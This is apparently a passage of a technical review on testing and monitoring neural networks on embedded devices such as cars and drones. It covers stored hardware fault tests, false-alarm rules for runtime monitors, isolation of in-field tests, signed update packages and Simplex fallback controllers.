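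The chip can also run the same program in three of the turns to detect bit flips. At the start of each cycle, it compares the stored values of the three copies. If one differs, the chip replaces it with a correct copy and repeats the cycle.

Strauch reports that his tests cover 100% of the testable stuck-at faults in a design that includes a processor and circuits for neural networks. He didn't inject faults to confirm this, because he considers his method of generating the tests sufficient. The circuits that detect and correct bit flips increased the size of the design by only 0.5% to 0.6%.

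That small figure leaves out the changes that let programs take turns. In the version for a custom chip, these changes increased the processor's area by 79%. The clock speed rose from 155 to 385 MHz, so the processor does more work per unit of area. But if four programs share it equally, each runs at about 96 MHz, which is 38% slower than a single program on the original processor. The tests don't interrupt the control program, but engineers still have to check that it meets its deadlines at the lower speed.

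### Storage for larger images

The image test library by Ruospo and colleagues took up only 467 kB because its six images measured 32 by 32 pixels. Many networks use images of 224 by 224 pixels, which contain

$$\left(\frac{224}{32}\right)^2=49$$

times as many pixels. If the first layer has the same number of filters (or output channels) and moves them across the image in the same steps, called the stride, each golden response also becomes 49 times as large. Six golden responses would take up 19.3 MB instead of 393 kB, and the whole library would take up 22.9 MB.

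A larger stride doesn't necessarily make the golden responses smaller. DenseNet-121 moves its filters two pixels at a time, so it applies them at a quarter as many positions as ResNet-20. But it has 64 filters instead of 16, so its golden responses are the same size.

Larger images can also hold more test values, so the library may need fewer images. The ResNet-20 library needs room for 16,384 values, and one colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528. If every value can still reach the right core, a single image might be enough, and the library would need about 3.8 MB.

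Running time is also a problem. If it grew in proportion to the number of pixels, a test with six large images would take about 17 milliseconds, twice the spare time in the camera example. The device could shorten the test by stopping after the first layer, because the test compares only that layer's output.

Storing a 32-byte hash of each response instead of the full response would solve most of the storage problem, reducing 19.3 MB to 192 bytes. It would save little time, because the device would still have to calculate and read the full output. Unlike a full response, a hash can't be used to identify the faulty core. It also can't be used to measure the size of an error, because a tiny rounding difference changes the hash as much as a broken multiplier does.

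One compromise is to store a four-byte code for each core's share of the output. With 128 cores and six images, the codes would take 3,072 bytes. They would still identify a faulty core and miss only about one in four billion random errors, but they could not allow for rounding differences.

The device can also store just the network's final output, as it can with Perlo's evenly balanced image. Porsia, Perlo and colleagues (2025) tested such an image in *Image Test Libraries for the in-field test of ultra-low-power devices*, and its expected class scores took only ten bytes. With this image, 96.01% of a sample of 551 simulated multiplier faults changed the predicted digit. The figure for an ordinary picture of a digit was 94.93%, a difference well within the sampling error of 3.8 percentage points. An image made up only of fault-revealing values had the lowest figure, 90.40%, probably because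 many of the errors it caused in the first layer were too small to change the final answer.

Test code also needs memory. Kapfhammer, Soffa and Mossé ran tests of Java programs on devices with very little memory by removing compiled code from memory as the tests ran (*Testing in resource-constrained execution environments*, 2005). This could shorten testing by 34% and reduce code size by 78%.

### Recovering from bit flips before the next image

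Some devices must detect and repair damaged weights without missing a deadline. A common solution is triple modular redundancy, which compares three identical copies and corrects any copy that disagrees with the other two. On a small device, the extra work may force engineers to use a smaller, less accurate network.

Rajagede, Santriaji and colleagues (2025), in *NAPER*, developed an alternative for the Jetson Nano. They train two networks with the same structure separately and average their answers, which usually gives better accuracy than either network alone. For each pair of corresponding weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the device also stores the sum

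$$\delta=\theta_1+\theta_2.$$

Suppose the weights are 0.5 and 0.25, so the stored sum is 0.75. If a bit flip turns 0.5 into −0.5, the weights add up to −0.25 and the check fails. The device then uses a checksum for each network's layer to find out which one is damaged. It restores the weight by subtracting the healthy one from the stored sum, which gives 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. (With most decimal weights, rounding could leave a tiny difference.)

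The scheduler runs a network only if the longest observed times for checking and inference fit into the time left before the deadline. If one of the two networks is damaged, the device uses only the other and repairs the damaged one in the spare time before the next image. During the repair, the device continues to produce results with slightly lower accuracy.

The test used four images a second and corrupted the weights five times over 50 images. NAPER met every deadline but needed about 201% extra memory, almost the same as triple redundancy. A system that reloaded healthy weights from disk needed less than 2% extra memory but missed some deadlines.

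NAPER was about 40% faster than triple redundancy, so it could use larger networks. At the tightest deadlines, it was also more accurate than triple redundancy, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In an example with a 200-millisecond deadline on CIFAR-100, NAPER reached about 74% accuracy, compared with about 67% for triple redundancy and almost 75% for an unprotected network.

Rajagede and colleagues designed NAPER for soft deadlines, such as those of a surveillance camera. Their worst-case times come from measurements, not formal analysis, so they don't guarantee that a car would meet a hard deadline. NAPER protects only the stored weights, so a faulty multiplier would require a different test. It can repair a layer only if the damage is confined to one of the two networks or to the stored sums.

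### Energy

Measurements of energy use are hard to find. Rajagede and colleagues report time and memory but not energy, and Strauch expects his design to save power but doesn't measure the saving. Engineers can make a rough estimate by multiplying power by time. Suppose the computer in the camera example draws 10 watts while working. An inference of 25 milliseconds then uses 250 millijoules, and a test of 0.35 milliseconds uses 3.5 millijoules. Testing after every image adds about 0.1 watts to the 7.5 watts needed for the inferences, which is negligible in a car.

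The result is different for a battery-powered sensor that processes one image an hour. If its tests and inferences take the same times as before and it tests itself every second, the 3,600 tests use about 50 times as much energy as the one inference, even without counting wake-up energy. Testing just before each image would add only 1.4% to the energy used for inference, and would still detect persistent faults before they could affect the next answer.

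## Keeping tests isolated, observable and up to date

A stored test can do harm even if it finishes in the time between two camera images. It runs on the computer that controls the car, and software that receives the network's output can't distinguish a test picture of a pedestrian from a real pedestrian. Engineers have to isolate the test from the rest of the system while running it on the same hardware and weights. They also need access to the values it checks, and have to protect the stored data and replace it when the model changes.

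### Side effects of a test

Suppose a car runs a test after every camera image, and the test image shows a pedestrian. If the test output reaches the braking software, the car may brake on an empty road. The test can also cause errors in the tracker, the program that follows objects from one image to the next. If the tracker accepts any object that appears in five of the last ten outputs, and live and test outputs alternate, it will accept the test pedestrian as real.

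Other side effects appear later. A monitor that keeps adjusting its healthy ranges would base them partly on a test image that never came from the car's camera. A safety log that lists test outputs as real detections could mislead accident investigators. Developers who train the next model on logged images could include the test image by mistake, and at 30 tests a second, an hour of driving would add 108,000 copies.

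Gazzola (2017), in *Field Testing of Software Applications*, says that tests run in the field must not destroy data or disturb other processes, and should use so few resources that users hardly notice. Developers might accept the risk, Gazzola explains, because many faults are hard to find before release. This was true of about 70% of the faults in 119 bug reports from open-source programs such as OpenOffice, most often because there were too many possible cases to try. The other 30% or so had escaped because of poor testing.

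### Ways to isolate a test

*A Framework for In-Vivo Testing of Mobile Applications* (Ceccato, Corradini and colleagues, 2020) describes several ways to isolate a test from normal operation. A machine that moves also needs a way to block commands to its brakes, steering or motors during a test.

| Method | How it works | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Test mode | Components mark test data and treat it differently | A component ignores the mark, or the device stays in test mode |
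| Copied state | The test runs on a copy of the program's memory | The copy leaves out files and external devices, and it uses other memory cells |
| Rollback | The device undoes the test's changes to memory afterwards | It cannot undo a message already sent or a brake already applied |
| Separate process or profile | The operating system keeps the test's data apart | Both sides still share the processor and external services |
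| Blocked actuator outputs | A gate stops commands before they reach the brakes or steering | Software before the gate still remembers the test, and a stuck gate blocks real commands |

One isolation method is rarely enough. Suppose a test image leads the braking controller to request light braking, and the gate blocks the command. Because the car doesn't slow down, the controller requests harder braking. When the gate reopens, the first live command may start from that exaggerated value.

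Stronger isolation can also make the test less useful, because a separate copy of the network doesn't use the live network's memory cells. Hardware tests work better when they share the live network's weights and arithmetic units but use separate storage for past outputs.

The image test library by Ruospo and colleagues makes it fairly easy to isolate tests. If the device stops the inference after the first layer, the network never produces a list of objects, so the tracker and the braking software receive nothing. A test that needs the network's final output, such as Perlo's evenly balanced image, requires a gate directly after the network.

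### In-vivo testing on Android phones

VATE, a framework by Ceccato and colleagues, is an early example with measured overhead. It tests Android apps on users' own phones, an approach called in-vivo testing, because developers can't try every combination of phone, operating system and settings before release. For one news-reading app, the model of possible settings allowed about $10^{58}$ combinations.

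VATE therefore compares the phone's current configuration with a list of tested ones. If the configuration is on the list, VATE does nothing. If the configuration is possible but untested, VATE runs the tests. If the configuration doesn't fit the developers' model, VATE reports it so that they can extend the model.

VATE isolates tests with a managed profile, an Android feature that keeps work apps separate from personal ones. It installs a second copy of the app in a test profile, where it shares no data with the user's copy. The test copy therefore lacks the user's settings, so developers must add a way to transfer any that a test depends on. They must also isolate external services themselves, or a test of a messaging app could send a real message.

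Ceccato and colleagues measured the overhead of monitoring with six apps on up to three phones. Processor load rose by less than 6% in relative terms, for example from 6.35% to 6.70% for a file manager on the cheapest phone. Memory use rose by less than 1.5%, and each exchange with the server added at most about 6 kB of network traffic. Random variation was often larger than the effect of monitoring.

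Running a test took longer, between 2.5 and 4.3 seconds on average, depending on the app. Some tests also take over the screen, so the proposal is to run one just before the phone locks. The experiment measured the overhead of testing but not how many faults the tests would find.

A phone can lock a few seconds late, but a car's camera network can't pause for that long while the car is moving. Few researchers have studied systems like the car's, which are harder to test. Of the 80 studies that Bertolino and colleagues reviewed, only ten dealt with embedded applications, and these focused on laboratory tests with field data. Most of the others tested software on servers, where it is easier to run a separate copy.

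### Guidelines for robots

Caldas and colleagues offer more general advice for robots that use ROS, the Robot Operating System. In ROS, programs called nodes exchange messages, mostly through named channels called topics. For example, a camera node might publish a list of objects on a topic that a braking node reads.

The researchers selected 27 relevant papers from the literature, then looked for practical examples in 1,088 open-source repositories. They revised their advice in response to expert comments, then received 55 questionnaire responses, 33 from developers and 22 from quality assurance staff. The final 20 guidelines include eight for developers and 12 for quality assurance teams.

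Three of them concern isolation. One is to isolate components, for example by placing an intermediary between two nodes. In the car, the intermediary could read the camera node's messages and pass only live detections to the braking node. Another is to give each node a single responsibility, which makes it easier to separate from the rest. The third is to decide how much overhead is acceptable before choosing a method. Caldas and colleagues note that researchers rarely report the overhead of isolation.

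Two other guidelines make robots easier to observe. Developers should provide an interface for checking and changing a node's state, such as whether it is active, and another for logging and filtering data. The researchers consider it unrealistic to expect testers to have the source code or know which events to log. They also warn that too much logging can slow the robot down and that careless logging can create security holes.

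A default setting can break the isolation between tests. According to the ROS documentation, programs in ROS 2, the newer version of ROS, find each other automatically, so tests that run in parallel can receive each other's messages. Giving each test its own domain number prevents this.

Even a perfectly isolated test can't show everything about how a robot will behave, because the robot's software and its surroundings affect each other. For example, running a car's neural network on a stored image can show that it still detects a pedestrian, but not that the car would stop in time.

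Most respondents considered the guidelines useful and clear, but the answers did not confirm that three of the guidelines applied to the respondents' own systems. These three concerned security and privacy, automated test generation, and models of the robot or its surroundings. The questionnaire collected opinions, so it does not show that robots built according to the guidelines fail less often. The team still maintains the online catalogue, *Guidelines for Developers and QA Teams*, and added new example tools in March 2026.

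### Access to the right signals

A well-isolated test is of little use if engineers can't read its result. TERMon and the image test library both need values from inside the network, so neither works as designed if an accelerator returns only the network's final answer. A supplier's camera module may output only a list of objects, which reveals even less.

Suppliers often withhold a model's internals for commercial reasons. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, an interview study by Heyn and colleagues, a participant who developed and tested automated driving functions said the network was a black box because the supplier didn't want to reveal the details. Heyn and colleagues recommend avoiding such restrictive intellectual property protection. As a compromise, the supplier could calculate the monitor's summaries inside the module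 and pass on only those. TERMon's eight features, for example, reveal much less about a model than its full activations or weights.

A car maker needs to agree on such an interface before the supplier finishes the module. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites the principle that the functions of a vehicle without human supervision must provide measures of their own quality during operation. It also describes methods for deriving the necessary monitors from the vehicle's safety argument or from a hazard analysis. Engineers could use these methods to decide which signals to request from the supplier.

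If the supplier refuses, engineers can still compare the module's output with other sources of information. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) notes that traditional safety monitors can treat a machine-learning system as a black box in this way. If the radar finds a vehicle 20 metres ahead and the camera module reports an empty road, at least one of them is wrong. But the disagreement doesn't show whether the cause is a damaged weight, a faulty multiplier or an unusual image.

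Companies that control their own models don't necessarily look inside them either. For *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues held seven group discussions with 37 practitioners from six organisations. Six of the groups tracked statistics of their models' predictions and five tracked statistics of the inputs, but the resulting catalogue lists no intermediate values from inside a model. Most of the groups worked in banking, financial technology or online retail, so car makers may well do things differently.

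### What practitioners report

Heyn and colleagues provide more direct evidence about safety-critical products. They interviewed ten people for 60 to 90 minutes each. Two were academic researchers with industry experience, and the others came from five companies working on telecommunications, cars, automated driving, industrial cameras and efficient deep learning.

Five participants had trouble defining metrics and limits for a monitor. One didn't know what confidence score would be enough to ensure a correct classification. Five also said the safety standards at their companies gave no suitable guidance on developing machine-learning models.

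Participants also worried about overhead, because a car has little spare computing power. One suggested running the monitor on a separate device, and also pointed out that requiring the monitor to confirm each detection reduces the number of correct detections. For example, if a network finds 95 of 100 pedestrians and the monitor wrongly rejects 3% of these detections, the car will respond to only about 92 pedestrians.

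A safety manager explained that when components with different safety levels share a system, engineers must prevent them from interfering with each other, which requires memory protection and safe communication. A monitor on the same chip as the network therefore needs protection from the network, just as the live system needs protection from the test.

Heyn and colleagues recommend dividing the safety requirements between the model and the monitor. This could make the monitor smaller and faster, but developers would then have to show that the model meets its share of the requirements.

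A larger survey, *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Grundy and colleagues, 2025), found similar difficulties in other industries. It collected answers from 91 practitioners in 11 countries, about a third of whom described challenges with monitoring. The most common theme was operational overhead (40%), which included extra work for staff as well as computing resources. Setup and configuration came next (31%), including the choice of metrics and alarm thresholds. Only 6% of the answers about deployment mentioned edge devices, so the survey provides little evidence about the limits of a car's computer.

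### Protecting the checks from alteration

A check can't be trusted if somebody can change the data it relies on. An attacker who replaces both the model and the golden responses can make every stored test pass. Anyone who could widen TERMon's healthy ranges could prevent alarms without changing the rest of the monitor. Accidental damage tends to cause false alarms instead. If a bit flips in a golden response, an exact comparison will fail every time, even on healthy hardware.

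Manufacturers can protect the data with a digital signature, a code that only they can create but every device can verify. One signature should cover the model, test inputs, golden responses and limits, because with separate signatures an attacker could combine a genuine new model with genuine old limits. The device should also refuse packages older than a set version, or an attacker could reinstall an old one with a known weakness.

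A signature checked only at installation doesn't detect later damage. The device can store a hash of each golden response and check the response against it before reporting a hardware fault. If the hash doesn't match, the reference data is damaged and the test result is meaningless.

Test inputs that guard against tampering, such as sensitive samples, also need to stay secret, because an attacker who knew them could try to evade them. Publishing a library of test images for detecting hardware faults would do little harm, because a faulty multiplier doesn't change in response to the images.

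The test interface gives attackers another way into the device. They could use it to feed false images to the network, block the brakes or read values that help to copy the model. Bertolino and colleagues warn that the infrastructure for field testing can introduce safety and security threats, which the benefits of testing must outweigh.

Engineers can reduce the risk by accepting only signed tests, limiting which programs can start them, and having any block on the brakes end automatically after a few milliseconds. They can also remove functions that only the laboratory needs. One respondent to the questionnaire by Caldas and colleagues wrote that certification bodies would never approve fault-injection code in a safety system.

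### Changes that make a check invalid

Golden responses and limits are specific to a particular model on particular hardware. Retraining changes the weights, and so does quantisation, which stores them with fewer bits. Either can make the same test image produce a different output. For example, if quantisation rounds a weight from 0.337 to 0.35, multiplying it by a pixel value of 7 gives 2.45 instead of 2.359. An exact comparison with the old golden response would then fail even on healthy hardware.

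Results can change even if the weights stay the same, because a new compiler may add the same numbers in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic,

$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0,$$

because the format can't represent the extra 1 in such a large number. But

$$(100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1=1.$$

Differences in a real network are usually much smaller. Engineers can allow for them with a tolerance, but the test will then miss faults whose effects are smaller than the tolerance.

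| Change | Golden responses | Limits on internal activity | Fault coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining or quantisation | Record again | Calibrate again | Recalculate for the new weights |
| New compiler or software library | May differ slightly | Probably still valid, but need checking | May fall if the work moves to different cores |
| New chip revision | May differ slightly | Probably still valid, but need checking | Recalculate for the new circuit |

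An outdated golden response usually causes an obvious failure, but an outdated limit may raise no alarm. Suppose a neuron's healthy maximum was 40 in the old model and is 25 in the retrained one. A monitor still using the old limit would miss a fault that raises the neuron's value to 35. Rules about physical behaviour stay valid longer. For example, the rule that a car must start braking within 0.3 seconds does not depend on the model's weights, so it still applies after retraining.

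People have to do this work for every release. In their 2026 review of 94 sources, Naveed and colleagues found that monitoring tools largely automate observation and detection, while people still do much of the configuration and investigation. A car maker that retrains its model every month therefore needs to plan for new checks every month.

### Updating the model and its checks together

The safest approach is to treat the model and its checks as a single product. An update could follow these steps:

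1. Decide exactly what to release, including the weights, number format, compiler, software libraries and supported chip revisions.
2. Generate or select test inputs for the new weights and calculate their fault coverage.
3. Record golden responses on several healthy devices of each chip revision, running every input many times to measure rounding differences. Calibrate the limits on healthy data that was not used for training.
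4. Test the checks themselves. Healthy devices should pass, and faults injected in the laboratory should raise alarms.
5. Put the model and checks into one signed package with one version number and a list of the hardware it supports.
6. Send the package to the car, which stores it beside the old one, verifies the signature and looks for its own hardware on the list.
7. Run the new tests on the new model while the car is parked and its actuators are blocked.
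8. If the tests pass, switch to the new model and checks in a single step. If they fail, keep the old model and the old checks.
9. Test again after the restart, and keep the old package until the new one has worked for an agreed period. Only then should the device start refusing the old version.

The sixth step works like VATE's list of tested configurations. If a car's replacement computer contains a chip revision that the engineers never tested, the car should report this instead of installing the package.

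The golden responses must come from the healthy devices in the third step. If each car recorded its own golden responses after the update, a faulty multiplier would put its errors into the reference data and then pass every later test.

If the new tests fail in the parked car, running the old model with its old tests can help find the cause. If those fail too, the hardware is probably faulty. If they pass, the new package may be damaged, but the hardware could still be at fault, because some multiplier faults are testable with one model's weights but not with another's. The new tests can therefore reveal a fault the car may have had for months.

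## False alarms and the response to a failed check

When a check fails, the device has to respond, and the response can be dangerous too. A car that brakes hard on a motorway because of a false alarm may cause an accident. Before engineers choose a response, they need to know how often the alarms will be false and how much harm responding to true ones will prevent.

### Combining flags over time

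At 30 images a second, TERMon's false-positive rate of 1.03% means about 1,100 false flags an hour, or one every three seconds.

Sateesan and Dushku therefore raise an alarm only when the monitor has flagged at least two of the last three inferences. Suppose the monitor flags each inference with probability $p$, independently of the others. There are three ways to get exactly two flags in three inferences, each with probability $p^2(1-p)$, and one way to get three flags, with probability $p^3$. The chance that a window of three inferences raises an alarm is therefore

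$$P=3p^2(1-p)+p^3.$$

For $p=0.0103$, this is about 0.00032, or 34 windows an hour that raise an alarm. The windows overlap, so one incident can produce several of them. A new alarm starts only if the monitor flags the current inference and exactly one of the previous two, and did not flag the inference before those. This has a probability of $2p^2(1-p)^2$, which gives about 22 separate alarms an hour.

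A stricter rule requires four flags in the last six inferences. Sateesan and Dushku calculate that it would raise one false alarm every 9.2 million healthy inferences, or about every 85 hours of driving. This is a rate of separate alarms, so the comparable figure is the 22 an hour.

| Rule | Alarming windows | Separate false alarms | Chance of detecting the least obvious harmful corruption within 12 inferences |
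|---|---|---|---|
| Any flag | 1,100 an hour | 1,100 an hour | Over 99.9% |
| Two of three | 34 an hour | 22 an hour | At least 99% |
| Four of six | One in 56 hours | One in 85 hours | 93.6% |

The last column refers to the harmful corruption that TERMon flagged least often, on 66.5% of inferences. The stricter rule has little downside here because the fault persists.

Requiring several flags before raising an alarm causes a much longer delay when the monitor flags only a small share of faulty inputs. Suppose a failing camera keeps delivering images that TERMon flags 13.6% of the time, as it did with photographs of house numbers. The two-of-three rule would then take about 36 inferences on average to raise an alarm, or 1.2 seconds. The four-of-six rule would take more than 15 seconds, and a car moving at 20 metres per second would travel over 300 metres in that time.

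### False flags in successive images

All these figures depend on flags being independent, but successive video images show almost the same scene. Suppose unusual but harmless scenes, such as low sun on a wet road, cause all the false flags, and each scene lasts for ten images. The monitor would still flag about 1,100 images an hour, but in about 110 bursts, each of which would trigger both rules. The stricter rule would then give about 110 false alarms an hour instead of one in 85 hours.

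Real flags probably fall somewhere between these extremes. Sateesan and Dushku's experiment can't show where because it used separate photographs, and they say that choosing a rule requires healthy recordings in their original order. Even images that are not consecutive can be too similar to treat as independent. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* assigns all images of the same runway to either the training set or the validation set, because a random split would have put near-copies of the training images into the validation set.

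Engineers can avoid the assumption by counting alarms per hour on long recordings of healthy driving. But to be 95% confident that false alarms occur less than once in 85 hours, they would need about 255 hours of varied driving without a false alarm.

### Hazards avoided and availability lost

A low false-alarm rate doesn't make a monitor useful, and neither does a talent for spotting unusual inputs, since the network may handle those correctly. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed judging a monitor by its effect on the whole system. Let $S$ be the system's average safety score and $M$ its average score for getting its job done. They define three measures:

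$$\text{safety gain}=S_{\text{with monitor}}-S_{\text{without}}$$

$$\text{residual hazard}=S_{\text{perfect network}}-S_{\text{with monitor}}$$

$$\text{availability cost}=M_{\text{without}}-M_{\text{with monitor}}$$

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system. Engineers have to choose what the scores count, and this choice can change whether they judge a monitor to be good or bad.

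In one experiment, a simulated car drove along a city street and a pedestrian stepped out from between parked cars. The researchers ran 53 simulations with disturbances such as smoke, rain and sun flare. The monitor stopped the car if the image contrast was too low or an object suddenly appeared ahead. In another experiment, a drone had to choose an emergency landing zone from a camera image, and the monitor rejected zones that seemed to contain roads or buildings.

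| Experiment | What the scores count | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Errors in single images | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Car | Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |
| Drone | Unsafe zones rejected | 0.805 | 0.195 | Not used |
| Drone | Safety of the final landing place | 0.108 | 0.212 | Not used |

The car's monitor caught about three quarters of the images with detection errors and needlessly rejected only 6.5% of all images, but it prevented only half of the accidents and cut driving time by 80%. The car stopped for good at the first alarm, so one false alarm early in a drive ended the drive. At a rate of 6.5%, independent false alarms would stop the car after about 15 of the 220 images in a drive.

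A false alarm can reduce safety as well as availability. If the drone's monitor rejects a good landing zone and there is no other, the drone stops its motors and opens a parachute wherever it is. Scoring each zone separately does not measure this risk, because it ignores good zones that the monitor rejected.

### Later evaluations

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* later used the same measures to test three monitors on a network that finds runways in simulated images from landing aircraft. One monitor checked the aircraft's position and angle, one checked image properties such as brightness, and one compared the network's internal activity with records of normal operation. The network made errors on 20.2% of the 2,212 images.

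| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 |
| Image properties | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 |
| Internal activity | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 |

Together, the three monitors caught almost half of the errors, but they rejected about three good images for each bad one. The researchers conclude that this makes availability too low for safety-critical use. The monitors complemented each other, since their combined gain was not far below the sum of their separate gains.

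On heavily blurred images, the image-property monitor left no residual hazard because it rejected every image, including the 38.4% that the network had handled correctly. A safety gain therefore means little unless the loss of availability is reported with it.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) compared four monitors for a car's object detector with one that raised alarms at random. The four monitors used information such as weather, time of day and brightness. Two of them, a decision tree and a simple statistical classifier, were no better than the random monitor at catching images in which the detector had missed objects.

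The same paper counts a missed object as hazardous only if it is a stopped car ahead. In its example, the tracking software loses a car only after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. A neural-network monitor caught most of the hazardous misses but needlessly rejected 77% of images. The paper's own monitor needlessly rejected only 3% but caught none of the hazardous misses. Only about ten images contained hazardous misses, too few to rank the monitors firmly. The safety gain and residual hazard should also add up to the same total for each monitor, since the images were the same, but they don't, so small differences between monitors mean little.

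### Choosing a response

A device can respond to a failed check in several ways.

| Response | When it helps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | The deviation is probably harmless | The fault continues |
| Repeat the test | A brief error may have caused the failure | A fault that comes and goes may pass |
| Reload the model | The stored weights have changed | The function is unavailable during the reload, and faulty hardware stays faulty |
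| Degrade the function | Part of it still works reliably | People may expect more than it can now do |
| Switch to a fallback controller | The system has to keep moving | The fallback may take over too late or depend on the same faulty data |
| Stop | Standing still is safe | Standing still may be dangerous |

Ferreira and colleagues point out that most studies of monitors don't investigate the response to an alarm. They describe several ways to degrade a function or replace part of it, such as switching to a backup sensor, removing fog from an image, or reporting a "vehicle" when the system can't tell a car from a truck. They warn that handing control to a human driver is hazardous when the situation needs a fast reaction, and that emergency braking may be unsafe on a motorway. Logged images can help developers retrain the network later, but they don't help during the current drive.

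The best response to an alarm depends on its cause, which a second check can often narrow down. If TERMon raises an alarm, the device can hash the weights and run a stored hardware test. A wrong hash suggests that the weights have changed, and the device can reload the original ones. If the hash is correct but the hardware test fails repeatedly, the arithmetic circuits are probably faulty, so reloading the weights would waste time. If both checks pass, the cause may be an unusual scene, and a car might slow down until the alarms end.

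This makes the looser rule much more practical. With the two-of-three rule, 22 false alarms an hour would trigger 22 short tests, each lasting a few milliseconds, instead of 22 emergency stops. But the tests can't confirm that the network is misreading the scene, so alarms about possible misreadings still need a cautious response.

When repair takes time, the device needs a fallback until the repair is done. NAPER, for example, keeps one network running while it repairs the other. Most devices have only one network, so they need a different fallback.

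### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture is a common design for switching to a fallback controller. As *Certified Control* (2021) describes it, a high-performance controller normally runs the system and may use methods that are hard to verify, such as neural networks. A simpler controller, built conservatively and checked thoroughly, stands by. A decision module chooses which one is in control. The simpler controller doesn't have to do the whole job, so in a car it might only brake and steer to the side of the road.

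The decision module must switch to the fallback while the fallback can still keep the system safe. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has not crashed yet but which no controller can save. Engineers therefore define a recovery region, the set of states from which the fallback can always keep the system safe, and the module switches at the edge of this region.

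For a car approaching an obstacle, the edge is easy to calculate. Let $v$ be its speed, $a$ its braking deceleration and $\tau$ the total delay before the brakes act. If the speed stays constant during the delay, the car needs a distance of

$$d=v\tau+\frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A car travelling at 20 metres per second, with a deceleration of 8 m/s² and a delay of 0.3 seconds, needs 6 + 25 = 31 metres to stop. If the module switches when the obstacle is 28 metres away, the car travels 6 metres before braking and has only 22 left. It hits the obstacle at about 7 metres per second.

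$\tau$ includes any time the monitor needs to raise an alarm. If the monitor needs another 0.4 seconds to collect twelve inferences, the car must switch at 39 metres. The module checks the car only at intervals, so the car can leave the recovery region between checks. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common remedy, which is to shrink the region by the most that the system's state can change in one interval.

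The size of the region depends on conditions. On a wet road with half the deceleration, the same car with the original 0.3-second delay needs 56 metres to stop. If engineers use the wet-road limit everywhere, the fallback takes control 25 metres too early on a dry road. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that switching conditions calculated in advance take little computing time, but their guarantees depend on the accuracy of that calculation and can be too cautious.

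An alternative is to replace advance verification of the fallback with runtime checks, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) do in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. They proved their design safe, and in simulated groups of F-16 aircraft it prevented collisions even though the neural-network controllers sometimes gave unsafe commands. However, the checks need computing time, and a small device may have little to spare.

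Engineers must also decide when the main controller gets control back. Hobbs and colleagues call a switch unlatched if it returns control as soon as the system is back in the safe region. An unlatched switch can make the car alternate rapidly between driving and braking. A latched switch waits for a separate condition, such as a human reset. After a suspected hardware fault, a latched switch that waits for several passed tests is safer, because the car may return to a safe distance while its multiplier is still broken.

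Restarts raise the same timing problem. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) covers control tasks built on the Simplex design. The device must restart early enough that the vehicle stays recoverable until the restart finishes.

Simplex can respond to a bad command from the main controller without identifying its cause, but it needs the positions of the car and the obstacles. If the camera network supplies those positions, the network's mistakes also affect the decision module, as they do NASA's rule against drifting right. Ferreira and colleagues consider it hard to design simple controllers that don't use machine learning to interpret their surroundings. Radar can measure distance independently, but it may not distinguish a pedestrian from a signpost. Zheng and colleagues still recommend Simplex as the runtime layer for vehicles and robots that use large general-purpose models, with a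 decision module that uses monitors developers have calibrated by testing.

### Accidental faults and attacks

A response that corrects an accidental fault can fail against an attack. Reloading the weights fixes a random bit flip, but an attacker can flip bits again after the reload. The device may then spend most of its time reloading, which can suit the attacker just as well as a corrupted model.

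The device can count reloads to help distinguish random bit flips from other causes of corruption. Suppose random flips damage a model once in 10,000 hours on average. The chance of another one in the hour after a reload is about 1 in 10,000, so a second corruption within that hour almost certainly has another cause, such as an attack or a worn-out memory cell. Loading the model into different memory would avoid the worn-out cell, while an attack may require the device to stop untrusted programs and cut network connections. The device should stop relying on the model until somebody finds the cause.

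An attacker may also trigger alarms deliberately. If two flagged images in a row make a delivery robot shut down, somebody with a printed pattern or a bright lamp could stop it in the street without breaking into its software. With a latched switch, a few seconds of interference could disable the robot until a technician arrives. Repeated false alarms might also lead the operator to turn the monitor off, which would make a different attack easier.

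Ignoring frequent alarms could let an attacker hide real damage among false alarms, so it is better to make the strongest responses depend on evidence that is harder to fake. A pattern held up to a camera can trigger TERMon, but it can't change the hash of the weights or the result of a stored hardware test. If only the camera image looks wrong, the robot can slow down and use its other sensors, then resume normal speed once the image looks right again.

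### Arguments over automatic shutdown

The main argument for automatic action is speed. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The arrangement is the same as in Simplex, except that the main controller was a human.

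That system took control without shutting anything down. A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in mid-air, so its safe state is usually a controlled flight path, such as circling. A car or a hovering drone has an easier option because it can stop in a safe place.

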